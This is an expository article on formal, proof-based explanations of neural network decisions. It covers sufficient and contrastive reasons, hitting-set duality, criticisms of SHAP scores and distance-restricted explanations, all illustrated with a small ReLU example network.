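# Formal explanations of neural network decisions and what their components mean

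## Neural network decisions and proofs about them

A formal explanation of a neural network's decision is a set of parts of the input and a mathematical proof that those parts alone determine the decision. For a network that grants or refuses loans, the set might contain an applicant's income and existing debt. The proof would show that anyone with the same income and debt gets the same answer, whatever their age, address or occupation. This work is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make machine-learning outputs understandable to people. The proofs use tools from formal verification, which computer scientists first developed to prove that hardware and software behave as intended.

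### Classifiers, scores and ReLU units

A classifier is a function that takes a list of feature values and returns one class from a finite set. A feature is an input variable, such as a person's income or the brightness of a pixel. Each feature has its own range of allowed values, and the feature space is the set of all combinations of these values. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, also requires that the function not be constant. If every input got the same class, there would be nothing to explain.

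A neural network computes this function in layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$$

A ReLU unit turns a negative sum into zero and passes a positive sum through unchanged, so it acts as a switch that is either off or on. Once the position of every switch is known, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Proofs about these networks rely heavily on this fact.

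The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities with a final step called softmax. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) leaves softmax out of its analysis because it never changes which score is highest. When there are only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the answer.

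Here is a network of that kind, small enough to check by hand. The example network has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one score:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_3 - 1) - 0.5$$

The network outputs "accept" when s is positive and "reject" otherwise. The particular input being classified is called an instance. For the instance (1,1,1), both units compute 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so s = 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the output is "accept". For (1,0,0), both units compute 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so s = −0.5 and the output is "reject".

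### Testing and proving

Evaluating the network at two inputs shows its decisions for only those two out of infinitely many, and even a thousand evaluations can miss a counterexample. The claim that the example network accepts every input with x1 equal to 1 and both x2 and x3 at least 0.24 is false, because the score at (1, 0.24, 0.24) is −0.02. When x1 is 1, the score is x2 + x3 − 0.5, so the claim fails only where x2 + x3 is 0.5 or less, a corner that makes up about one part in 2,900 of the set. A test of a thousand random inputs would find no counterexample roughly seven times out of ten.

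Raising the limit from 0.24 to 0.26 makes the sum x2 + x3 at least 0.52 and the score at least 0.02, so the network accepts every input in the set. This arithmetic covers infinitely many inputs, which sampling cannot do.

In real networks, these slivers can be much harder to find. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs while classifying the inputs around them correctly. They then tested each case with a strong adversarial attack, a search that changes an input in small steps towards a wrong answer, and kept only the 206 cases where the attack failed to find the error. Anyone who relied on the attack would have judged these cases safe.

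What a proof has to establish has the form

$$\forall x \in C:\; h(x) > 0$$

where C is a set of inputs and h(x) is the margin by which the expected class beats its nearest rival. For the example network and the class "accept", h is simply s. The set C is often a small region around one instance, containing every input whose features each lie within some distance ε of their original values.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove such statements. Given the network, the set of inputs and the property, it may return a proof that the property holds on the whole set, or a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property. A complete verifier always returns one of these results, given enough time, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". Both kinds need to be sound, which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines to mean that every property the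 verifier reports as true is true.

Completeness is possible for ReLU networks because their units act as on/off switches. The example network has two switches, so there are four combinations. Within each combination the score is linear, and finding its lowest value is routine. Larger networks call for branch-and-bound, which splits the problem by fixing one switch at a time and abandons a branch as soon as a quick calculation settles it. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives a short argument that this procedure must end, since the network has finitely many units and only a linear problem remains once every switch is fixed. However, it can still take a very long time. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each has only 300 units, but 300 switches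 have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Exact verification is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and *E-Globe* (2026) gives this as the reason complete verifiers scale poorly.

Incomplete verifiers save time by calculating with ranges that are certain to contain the true values but may be too wide. For example, the example network accepts every input with x1 = 1 and x2 + x3 = 1, since the score is always 0.5. But a method that records only the range of each feature lets x2 and x3 vary independently between 0 and 1, so it concludes that the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5. It therefore returns "unknown", although the property is true. In bigger networks this loss of precision builds up from layer to layer, because units that share inputs do not vary independently. *FAME* (2026) makes the same point about explanations, which can be valid even when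 the verifier cannot prove them. Any proof that such a method does return is still valid, because the true values cannot lie outside the ranges.

The difference shows up in the yearly competition for these programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results on a main track of 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch-and-bound, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs an attack and then tries incomplete bounds, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. This pattern makes sense because a proof has to account for every input the property covers, while a single input is enough to refute it. Part of the gap in proofs may also come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

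A third entry, SobolBox, works by sampling and optimisation. It does report that properties hold, but its developer calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound", so they are strong test results, not proofs. The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, deducting 150 points for each one and awarding only 10 for a correct answer. Verifiers can also have bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their hidden errors to expose real faults in three well-known verifiers, including α,β-CROWN.

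### Explanations without proofs

A verifier checks whether a decision stays the same across a set of inputs that the user chooses. Someone who wants an explanation instead needs to know which features keep the decision from changing. The best-known tools for this do not use a verifier. LIME generates inputs close to the instance, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple, readable model to them. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for the output, using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Anchors looks for a set of features that, once fixed, very probably keep the class the same while the others vary according to a chosen distribution. All three are heuristic, because they evaluate the network on a limited number of inputs and prove nothing about the rest. In the example network, if x1 is fixed at 1 and x2 and x3 are drawn uniformly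 at random, the output is "accept" 87.5 percent of the time. If 85 percent counted as "very probably", x1 alone would be an acceptable anchor for the instance (1,1,1), even though the network rejects (1,0,0).

How much this matters depends on the use. Marques-Silva, one of the founders of the formal approach, is uncompromising. He cites proofs that SHAP-style scores can mislead the people who rely on them, though he blames the particular game used to define the scores, not Shapley values themselves. But LIME only needs to run the network, so it can treat almost any classifier as a black box. Verifiers are far more limited. Bassan estimates in *Formal XAI* that the networks they could handle grew from fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 to about ten million in 2023–2025, still too few for the leading models.

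### The origins of formal explanations

The formal alternative has two starting points, less than a year apart. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) studied classifiers that compute the probability of a class from a diagram of probabilistic dependencies. They looked for sets of features that, when fixed, keep the decision the same however the other features change. They called such a set a prime-implicant explanation if no feature can be dropped from it.

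Their running example is a university admissions classifier with four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam passed, and good grades. It admits an applicant when the computed probability is at least 0.50. For an applicant with all four features, work experience and good grades are enough for admission. The four possible combinations of the other two features give probabilities of 0.9057, 0.9732, 0.9890 and 0.9971, all above the threshold. Shih and colleagues compare this prime-implicant explanation, which keeps the decision with probability 1, with an anchor, which keeps it with high probability.

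The term "prime implicant" is much older than explainable AI. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) traces its use through the simplification of electrical circuits, the diagnosis of faulty systems, and reliability analysis, where prime implicants describe the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail.

To find their explanations, Shih and colleagues first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, a chart that reaches the same answer by branching on one feature after another. For a classifier that predicted the party of US Congress members from 16 votes, the diagram had 630 nodes. In the worst case, a diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of features, which rules the method out for most images.

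Ignatiev and colleagues started from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, and avoided compilation. The observation is the class, the hypotheses are the instance's feature values, and the network is the background theory. They wrote the network as a system of constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU is on, and used a general-purpose solver to check whether a given handful of feature values forces the class. This works for any model that can be expressed as constraints a solver can handle, and they scaled it up to small networks that classify 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Marques-Silva has since pointed out that the two definitions, though proposed independently, are equivalent. Researchers now mostly use the term "abductive explanations".

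### What is proved and what it means

It is easy to confuse what has been proved about a neural network with what the proved statement means to a person who reads it. What has been proved is a definite claim about particular features, over a particular set of inputs, for a particular network. A second program could in principle check that claim, but solvers cannot determine what it means to a reader.

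Hardly anyone would notice the difference in the admissions example, because the features have names and "work experience and good grades were enough" already sounds like a reason. Explanations made of pixels can be harder to interpret. One of the digit explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed consisted mostly of the lower part of the picture, because their program had tried to discard pixels from the top down. They say the explanation is perfectly correct logically but "does not give any reasonable hint on why" the network chose that digit. When there are many features, a correct explanation may also be too long for anyone to understand. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues find a similar trade-off among more flexible kinds of formal explanation, where the ones that cover more inputs tend to be harder to read.

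The example network shows how different the two questions are. It accepts every input where x1 is 1 and x2 and x3 are both at least 0.26, and the proof doesn't depend on what the features stand for. If x1 is steady income, x2 is savings and x3 is a guarantor's backing, this reads like a sensible lending rule. The statement is equally true if the features are the brightness of three pixels, but then a reader learns almost nothing from it. If someone has labelled x1 "steady income" when it records years spent at one address, the proof still holds, but the reader believes something false.

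## Sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations and minimality

The example network accepts the instance (1,1,1). An applicant with those values could ask which of them were enough for acceptance, or which of them, if changed, could have led to a rejection. In a formal explanation, each answer is a set of features. Anyone who has all the answers to one question can work out all the answers to the other.

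### Keeping the class and changing it

Let v be the instance, κ(x) the class that the network assigns to an input x, and D the domain, meaning the set of inputs that the guarantee covers. A set of features S is a sufficient reason for the decision if

$$\forall x \in D:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

That is, every input in the domain that agrees with the instance on the features in S gets the same class as the instance. Fixing a feature means holding it at its value in the instance, and freeing it means letting it take any value the domain allows. If D is the whole feature space, a freed feature of the example network can take any value from 0 to 1, though proofs about larger networks often cover only a smaller domain.

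A sufficient reason stays sufficient when more features are added, because fixing an extra feature only shrinks the set of inputs to check, and the proof already covers all of them. The set of all features is therefore always a sufficient reason, but a useless one, because it covers only the instance itself. Researchers therefore look for minimal sufficient reasons, which stop being sufficient if any member is removed. Checking minimality takes one test per member, because a set that is insufficient without x2 is also insufficient without both x2 and x3. A set of 20 features needs 20 tests, although it has more than a million subsets. Marques-Silva points out that probabilistic versions of the definition lack the property that makes this possible. A smallest sufficient reason has the fewest members of any sufficient reason, which is a stronger requirement than minimality.

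The question about rejection calls for the opposite quantifier. A set of features Y can change the class if

$$\exists x \in D:\; \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge \kappa(x) \neq \kappa(v)$$

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features Y such that at least one input agrees with the instance on every feature outside Y but gets a different class.

With three features there are only eight sets to try. Raising a feature never lowers the example network's score, so acceptance is hardest when the freed features are all 0, and one evaluation gives the lowest possible score for each set. In the table, {1,2} stands for x1 and x2.

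| Set | Lowest score with the set fixed, the rest free | Lowest score with the set free, the rest fixed |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| {1} | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| {2} | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| {3} | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1,2} | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {1,3} | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| {2,3} | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| {1,2,3} | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A positive number in the middle column marks a sufficient reason. Three sets qualify, but {1,2,3} remains sufficient if either 2 or 3 is removed, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {1,2} and {1,3}. A negative number in the last column marks a set that can change the class, and the minimal sets there are {1} and {2,3}. Lowering x1 alone can cause the application to be rejected, but if x1 stays fixed, both x2 and x3 must be lowered.

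Both minimal sufficient reasons have two members, so both are also smallest. Minimal and smallest reasons differ at (0,0,0), which the network rejects. Fixing x1 at 0 keeps both ReLU units off, and so does fixing both x2 and x3 at 0. So {1} and {2,3} are minimal sufficient reasons for the rejection, but only {1} is smallest.

### Hitting-set duality

At (1,1,1), each minimal sufficient reason shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. For instance, {1,2} shares x1 with {1} and x2 with {2,3}. A set that shares a member with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons. To hit both {1} and {2,3}, a set must contain x1 and either x2 or x3, which gives {1,2}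 and {1,3}. To hit both {1,2} and {1,3}, it must contain either x1 or both x2 and x3, which gives {1} and {2,3}.

If S shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, then fixing S leaves all of Y free, so the class can change and S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with the instance on S but gets a different class. Changing the features outside S can then change the class, so those features include a contrastive explanation that shares nothing with S. The sufficient reasons are therefore the sets that contain at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Similar reasoning shows that the contrastive explanations are the sets that contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

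Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, took this result from the diagnosis of faulty systems. Raymond Reiter showed in 1987 that the minimal diagnoses of a faulty device are the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working properly. To apply his theorem, Ignatiev and colleagues combined the network, the instance's feature values and the false statement that the network outputs some other class, which together form a contradiction. A minimal set of feature values that preserves the contradiction is a minimal sufficient reason, and a minimal set whose removal resolves it is a contrastive explanation.

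### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. At (1,1,1) all three features are relevant and x1 is necessary, though not sufficient by itself. At (0,0,0) no feature is necessary. At (1,1,0) the only minimal sufficient reason is {1,2}, so x3 is irrelevant, even though raising x3 would raise the score.

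*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree that recommends films. For a 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85, the minimal sufficient reasons are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}. Duration is necessary, rating and year are relevant but not necessary, and whether the film is historical is irrelevant.

Because of the duality, a feature is in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it is in some contrastive explanation, as noted in Marques-Silva's survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022). Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the class. In the example network, x1 is necessary because, with x2 and x3 at 1, the score is 2x1 − 0.5 and the network rejects when x1 is 0.25 or below. If a feature has only a few possible values,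 a few evaluations are enough to test whether it is necessary, even in a large network. This makes necessity much easier to test than relevance, which *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) treats as a separate computational problem. A continuous feature has infinitely many values, so testing its necessity generally requires a proof, but only that feature varies in the proof.

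### Counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation only lists features, while a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values, though some writers use the two terms interchangeably. For the rejected instance (1,0,0), {2} is a contrastive explanation because some value of x2 leads to acceptance. "If x2 had been 1, the network would have accepted" is a counterfactual explanation.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares several kinds of counterfactual. Popular tools such as DiCE return one or more altered inputs that the model classifies differently. The philosophical account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, covers all the alternatives closest to the actual situation, of which there can be infinitely many. At (1,0,0), for example, changing x2 to any value above 0.5 leads to acceptance, and each resulting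 input differs from the instance in just one feature.

The paper proposes a third kind, the conjunctive counterfactual, which names the features to change, their new values, and the features that must stay as they are. It guarantees the new class whatever values the other features take. For (1,0,0), it could state that if x2 changes to 1 and x1 stays at 1, the network accepts whatever x3 is. A program finds a conjunctive counterfactual by computing a contrastive explanation and an input that shows the change, then computing a minimal sufficient reason for the new class at that input.

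They tested this on small ReLU networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, trained on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. Over 3,755 decisions, the set of features to change averaged 2.1 features, and half the time it contained only one. The minimal sufficient reasons for the networks' original decisions averaged 19.7 features. Changing a decision therefore usually took far fewer features than guaranteeing the original one. Short contrastive explanations are easier to read, but they do not identify the features that guaranteed an applicant's result.

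### The dispute over SHAP scores

Importance scores answer yet another question. A Shapley value starts from a function w that assigns a worth to every set of features. SHAP's choice for w(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. With F as the set of all features, the score of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\big)$$

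This is the same as fixing the features one at a time in a random order, recording how much the average changes when feature i is fixed, and taking the mean over all orders.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example where these scores mislead. Their decision tree has four yes-or-no features, here called A, B, C and D, and outputs 1 only when A is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. For the instance with all four at 0, the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient reason is {B, C, D}. With those three at 0, the output is 0 whatever A is. Yet the irrelevant feature, A, scores 0.1719, which is larger in absolute size than the −0.1198 that B, C and D each score.

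The score comes from inputs that differ from the instance in B, C or D. Every input with output 1 differs in this way and has A at 0, so fixing A at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows more generally that once a set is sufficient, adding another feature does not change the average. Every contribution to a SHAP score therefore comes from sets that are not yet sufficient.

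A defender of SHAP could answer that A's score is positive because A = 0 pushes the output towards 1 on average. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because A plays no role in either producing the output 0 or changing it. Much of this disagreement is over what counts as having no influence. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it changes the class of at least one input anywhere in the feature space. Feature A is useful but irrelevant to this decision. SHAP's rule that a feature without influence scores zero applies to features that are not useful, so A's positive score does not violate it. The score is misleading when someone takes it to show what this particular decision depended on.

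Marques-Silva and Huang checked how often Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, using all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 percent of the functions, this happens for at least one of the 16 inputs. Counted by individual decision, it happens about 10 percent of the time, and an irrelevant feature outranks all the others in only 0.16 percent of decisions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, but the proof does not show how common they are in trained networks.

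*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) attributes the problem to the function w and keeps the Shapley formula. For example, one model with two features, p and q, predicts 1 whenever p is 1. When p is 0, it predicts −0.5 if q is 0 and 1.5 if q is 1. For the instance (1,1), p alone guarantees the prediction, and q is irrelevant. The average prediction is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with p fixed, 1.25 with q fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing p first raises the average by 0.25 and fixing it second lowers it by 0.25, so p scores 0. Fixing q first adds 0.5 and fixing it second adds nothing, so q scores 0.25. Changing only the predictions for p = 0 could give q almost any score, even though those predictions have no bearing on an instance where p is 1.

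They repair this by setting w(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and 0 otherwise. Then p scores 1 and q scores 0. For the example network at (1,1,1), x1 completes a sufficient reason in four of the six orders in which the features can be added, and x2 and x3 in one order each, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Under this definition, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores resemble measures of voting power from the 1950s, which credit a voter for turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

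The repaired scores take a lot of computation because each one requires sufficiency checks on many sets of features. For large models, the tool that implements them, nuSHAP, checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so its scores are not proven to hold for the rest of the feature space. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared nuSHAP's top five features with SHAP's and found "essentially no correlation". That description is too strong for some of their smaller datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement was 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers and 0.0 for images of handwritten digits. Disagreement between the tools also doesn't show which one is right.

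An earlier experiment suggests more agreement between SHAP and contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues took a tree-based classifier that separates real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, and collected the pixels in its shortest contrastive explanations, about 60 of 784 per image. SHAP's top pixels included 40 percent of them, compared with about 8 percent expected by chance.

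### One decision, many reasons

A single minimal sufficient reason can also mislead a reader who takes it for the complete explanation. Suppose a network has 21 features between 0 and 1 and accepts an input when their sum exceeds 10.5. If every feature is 1, any 11 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 such reasons. Someone who sees one of these learns that those 11 values guarantee acceptance. But the other ten features matter just as much, and are missing only because the program happened to choose a set without them.

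Suppose that x3 in the example network is a feature that the law forbids lenders to use. A lender who reports only {1,2} has given a correct explanation that omits x3, even though {1,3} is an equally good reason for the same decision. An auditor therefore has to test the relevance of x3, that is, whether it belongs to any minimal sufficient reason.

One answer is to list all the reasons, and the duality makes this possible without trying every set. A program proposes a minimal set that hits all the contrastive explanations found so far, and checks whether it is sufficient. If it is, the set is a new minimal sufficient reason. If not, the counterexample leads to a new contrastive explanation. In the example network, a program that has found only the contrastive explanation {1} proposes {1}. This fails at (1,0,0), which leads to {2,3}, and the next proposals, {1,2} and {1,3}, are both sufficient.

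Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal sufficient reason for thousands of decisions by tree-based classifiers on six datasets. The average number of reasons per decision ranged from 1.8 on a lending dataset to 59.2 on a dataset of German credit applicants. A reader could hardly compare that many, and listing them took about 17 seconds per decision.

Longer lists of reasons need a summary. The simplest one gives the relevant features and the necessary ones. The repaired Shapley values are another option, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) mentions alternatives to SHAP that use other measures of voting power. One could also count how many of the reasons contain each feature. For (1,1,1), x1 is in both reasons, and x2 and x3 are in one each. All such scores lose information about combinations. In the network with 21 features, every feature gets the same score, and the scores don't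 show that it takes 11 features to secure acceptance.

Counting the minimal sufficient reasons that contain a given feature is also hard. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that it is #P-complete even for decision trees, which are among the easiest classifiers to analyse. A fast method would therefore also solve a large class of counting problems that have no known fast method. Necessary features are much faster to find, but there may not be any. In the network with 21 features, no change to a single feature can reverse the decision, so the list of necessary features is empty.

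## What the guarantee covers

The minimal sufficient reasons for the network's acceptance of (1,1,1) are {1,2} and {1,3} when a freed feature can take any value from 0 to 1. On a smaller domain, the minimal sufficient reasons for the same decision are different. A claim that a set of features is sufficient is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which inputs it covers.

### Sufficient within a radius

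For image classifiers, the domain is usually a box around the instance. Each freed feature may move by at most a radius ε from its value in the instance and must stay within its normal range. At (1,1,1), every feature of the example network is at its maximum, so a freed feature varies between 1 − ε and 1. As before, acceptance is hardest when the freed features are at their lowest, so evaluating the network once with all of them at 1 − ε shows whether a set is sufficient.

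With nothing fixed, both units compute 1 − 2ε at that corner, so the score is 1.5 − 4ε (for ε up to 0.5) and stays positive while ε is below 0.375. Fixing only x1 raises both units to 1 − ε, so the score is 1.5 − 2ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.75. Fixing only x2 gives a score of 1.5 − 3ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.5 and stays at or below zero for every larger radius. With both x1 and x2 fixed, the score is 1.5 − ε, which is positive at every radius up to 1.

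| | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score, nothing fixed | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest score, {1} fixed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Lowest score, {2} or {3} fixed | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Lowest score, {2,3} fixed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Lowest score, {1,2} or {1,3} fixed | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | the empty set | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} |
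| Contrastive explanations | none | {1,2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |

At a radius of 0.6, x1 is sufficient by itself but not necessary, since {2,3} is also a reason. At a radius of 1, x1 is necessary but no longer sufficient. An applicant told only that "x1 was enough" would probably take this as a rule for all applicants, but the network rejects (1,0,0), so no such rule exists. A reason proved over the whole feature space, however, is sufficient at every radius, because each box contains all the smaller ones. It may still include features that are unnecessary at a smaller radius.

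At a radius of 0.3, the minimal reason is the empty set, because the network accepts every input in the box and no feature needs fixing. This fully answers whether measurement errors of up to 0.3 could have changed the decision, but it doesn't explain why the applicant was accepted. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2023) calls the empty set non-informative and requires that a good explanation method never return it. An empty explanation also doesn't show that the features had no influence, since lowering x1 to 0 is enough to get the applicant rejected. The explanation may be empty only because the radius is small. The scores of a ReLU network change continuously, so any decision with a positive margin has an empty explanation once ε is small enough. The radius at which the explanation stops being empty, 0.375 here, would be more informative.

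The effect of ε also depends on how distance is measured. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines these distance-restricted explanations for a family of measures. The box limits the largest change to any single feature. Another common measure adds up the changes to all the features. If that total can be at most 1, x1 can still fall to 0, but x2 and x3 cannot both do so, and {1} becomes the only minimal reason for accepting (1,1,1). In the box, the same radius of 1 gives two minimal reasons, {1,2} and {1,3}.

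Papers do not always make clear which domain the guarantee covers. *FAME* uses "abductive explanation" for the distance-restricted kind, while the 2019 definition covers the whole feature space. Marques-Silva calls the older kind "localized" because each explanation is computed for one instance but holds across the whole feature space.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input within the radius that the network classifies differently from the instance. A set of features is therefore sufficient within that radius exactly when every adversarial example changes at least one feature in the set. At a radius of 0.4, the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) scores −0.1 and is an adversarial example for (1,1,1). Every adversarial example at this radius changes all three features, so fixing any one feature rules out all the adversarial examples. At 0.6, some adversarial examples leave x3 unchanged,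 such as (0.4, 0.4, 1), so {3} is no longer sufficient.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove the general connection between adversarial examples and contrastive explanations. The features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive explanation, because changing those features can change the class. Conversely, every contrastive explanation comes with an adversarial example. The hitting-set duality also holds at each radius, as the last two rows of the table show. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes the special case in which there are no adversarial examples. There are then no contrastive explanations to hit, so the smallest set that hits all of them is the empty set. This happens at radius 0.3.

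As the radius grows, a set that can change the class never loses that ability. The contrastive explanations can still change, because a smaller set may gain the ability and replace a larger one. In the example network, {1,2,3} is replaced first by {1,2} and {1,3}, and then by {1} and {2,3}. The number of minimal sufficient reasons goes from one to three and then to two.

If distance is the number of features changed, contrastive explanations and adversarial examples are almost equivalent. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that if changing a set of k features can change the class, there is an adversarial example at distance k, and that any adversarial example at distance k gives such a set. The size of the smallest contrastive explanation is therefore the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Over the whole feature space, that distance is 1 for (1,1,1), because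 changing x1 is enough to change the class.

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) presented an earlier version of this link without a radius. It studied explanations that are not tied to a particular instance and guarantee a class for any input that matches them. Its example is a set of rules that predicts whether a restaurant customer will wait for a table. One explanation for "yes" is that the restaurant is partly full and the estimated wait is no more than an hour. One guarantee of "no" is an estimated wait of more than an hour, and another is an expensive restaurant that is not partly full. Each explanation for "yes" contradicts each guarantee of "no" on at least one feature. Otherwise, some input could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two classes. Huang and Marques-Silva added the radius because tools that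 test robustness work with distances, so the older result gave them nothing to compute.

Their version lets any such tool compute explanations if it can hold chosen features fixed. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), computing a distance-restricted explanation is about as hard as deciding robustness, apart from a factor for the number of features. However, a distance-restricted explanation does not hold globally. Marques-Silva reports "no observable improvements" since 2019 in computing unrestricted explanations for neural networks, so the progress on larger networks has come almost entirely from restricting the distance.

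If ε is a barely visible change in brightness, a minimal reason for an image's classification lists pixels that, if held fixed, ensure that barely visible changes to all the others will not alter the decision. The network may not be able to recognise the object from those pixels alone. If a network is trained to resist small changes, its explanations may be very short or empty, even if it uses information from every part of the image.

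### Inputs that never occur

Proofs over the whole feature space cover every combination of values, including many that could never occur in a real photo or loan application. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a classifier that separates images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Suppose a set of pixels guarantees "0" for every real image of a digit. If the remaining pixels can take any values, they might form part of a cat, and the classifier might output "1". The set would then not count as sufficient, because of an image that nobody would submit.

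The proof is still correct in such a case. A reason that covers every input also covers the realistic ones, but the unrealistic inputs force extra features into the explanation. Some users will want those features. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) notes that any exception may matter in a safety-critical system, and that an attacker need not send natural images. A bank that wants to explain its decisions about real applicants has less use for the extra features.

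The same paper describes a choice of domain in which every freed feature takes one preset "baseline" value, such as grey for a pixel. This takes much less computation, because testing a set requires only one evaluation of the network. With a baseline of 0.5 for each feature, the example network accepts (1, 0.5, 0.5), so {1} counts as sufficient. But this covers only one input, and the result depends on the baseline, since {1} fails if the baseline is 0.

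A more direct answer is to state which inputs can occur and to prove the decision only for those. Let C(x) mean that x satisfies the known constraints. A set S is then a sufficient reason if

$$\forall x:\; \Big(C(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

Suppose that in the example network x2 = 1 occurs only together with x1 = 1. Fixing x2 at 1 then also fixes x1 at 1, so the score is at least 0.5 whatever x3 is, and {2} is sufficient by itself. The other minimal reason, {1,3}, is unaffected. Feature x1 is no longer necessary, even though the network has not changed.

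Constraints can shorten reasons in sensible ways. In an example from *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, a classifier selects students for interviews based on the courses they took. Without constraints, the only reason for one student's selection is that the student skipped course L and took courses P and A. But every student must take P or L, so anyone who skipped L must have taken P, and the reason can be shortened to skipping L and taking A.

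Constraints between features can also produce reasons that have little to do with the classifier. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 exactly when the first is 0 and ignores the second. The constraint is that the first feature can be 1 only if the second is 1. For the instance (0,0), the second feature is then a minimal sufficient reason, because its being 0 forces the first to be 0. Cooper and Amgoud call this reason "logically correct" but superfluous. There can be very many such reasons. In a variant with 20 features, the classifier returns the value of the last one, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 19 are 1. When all the features are 1, every group of ten from those 19 is a minimal sufficient reason, which makes 92,378 reasons in addition to the last feature itself.

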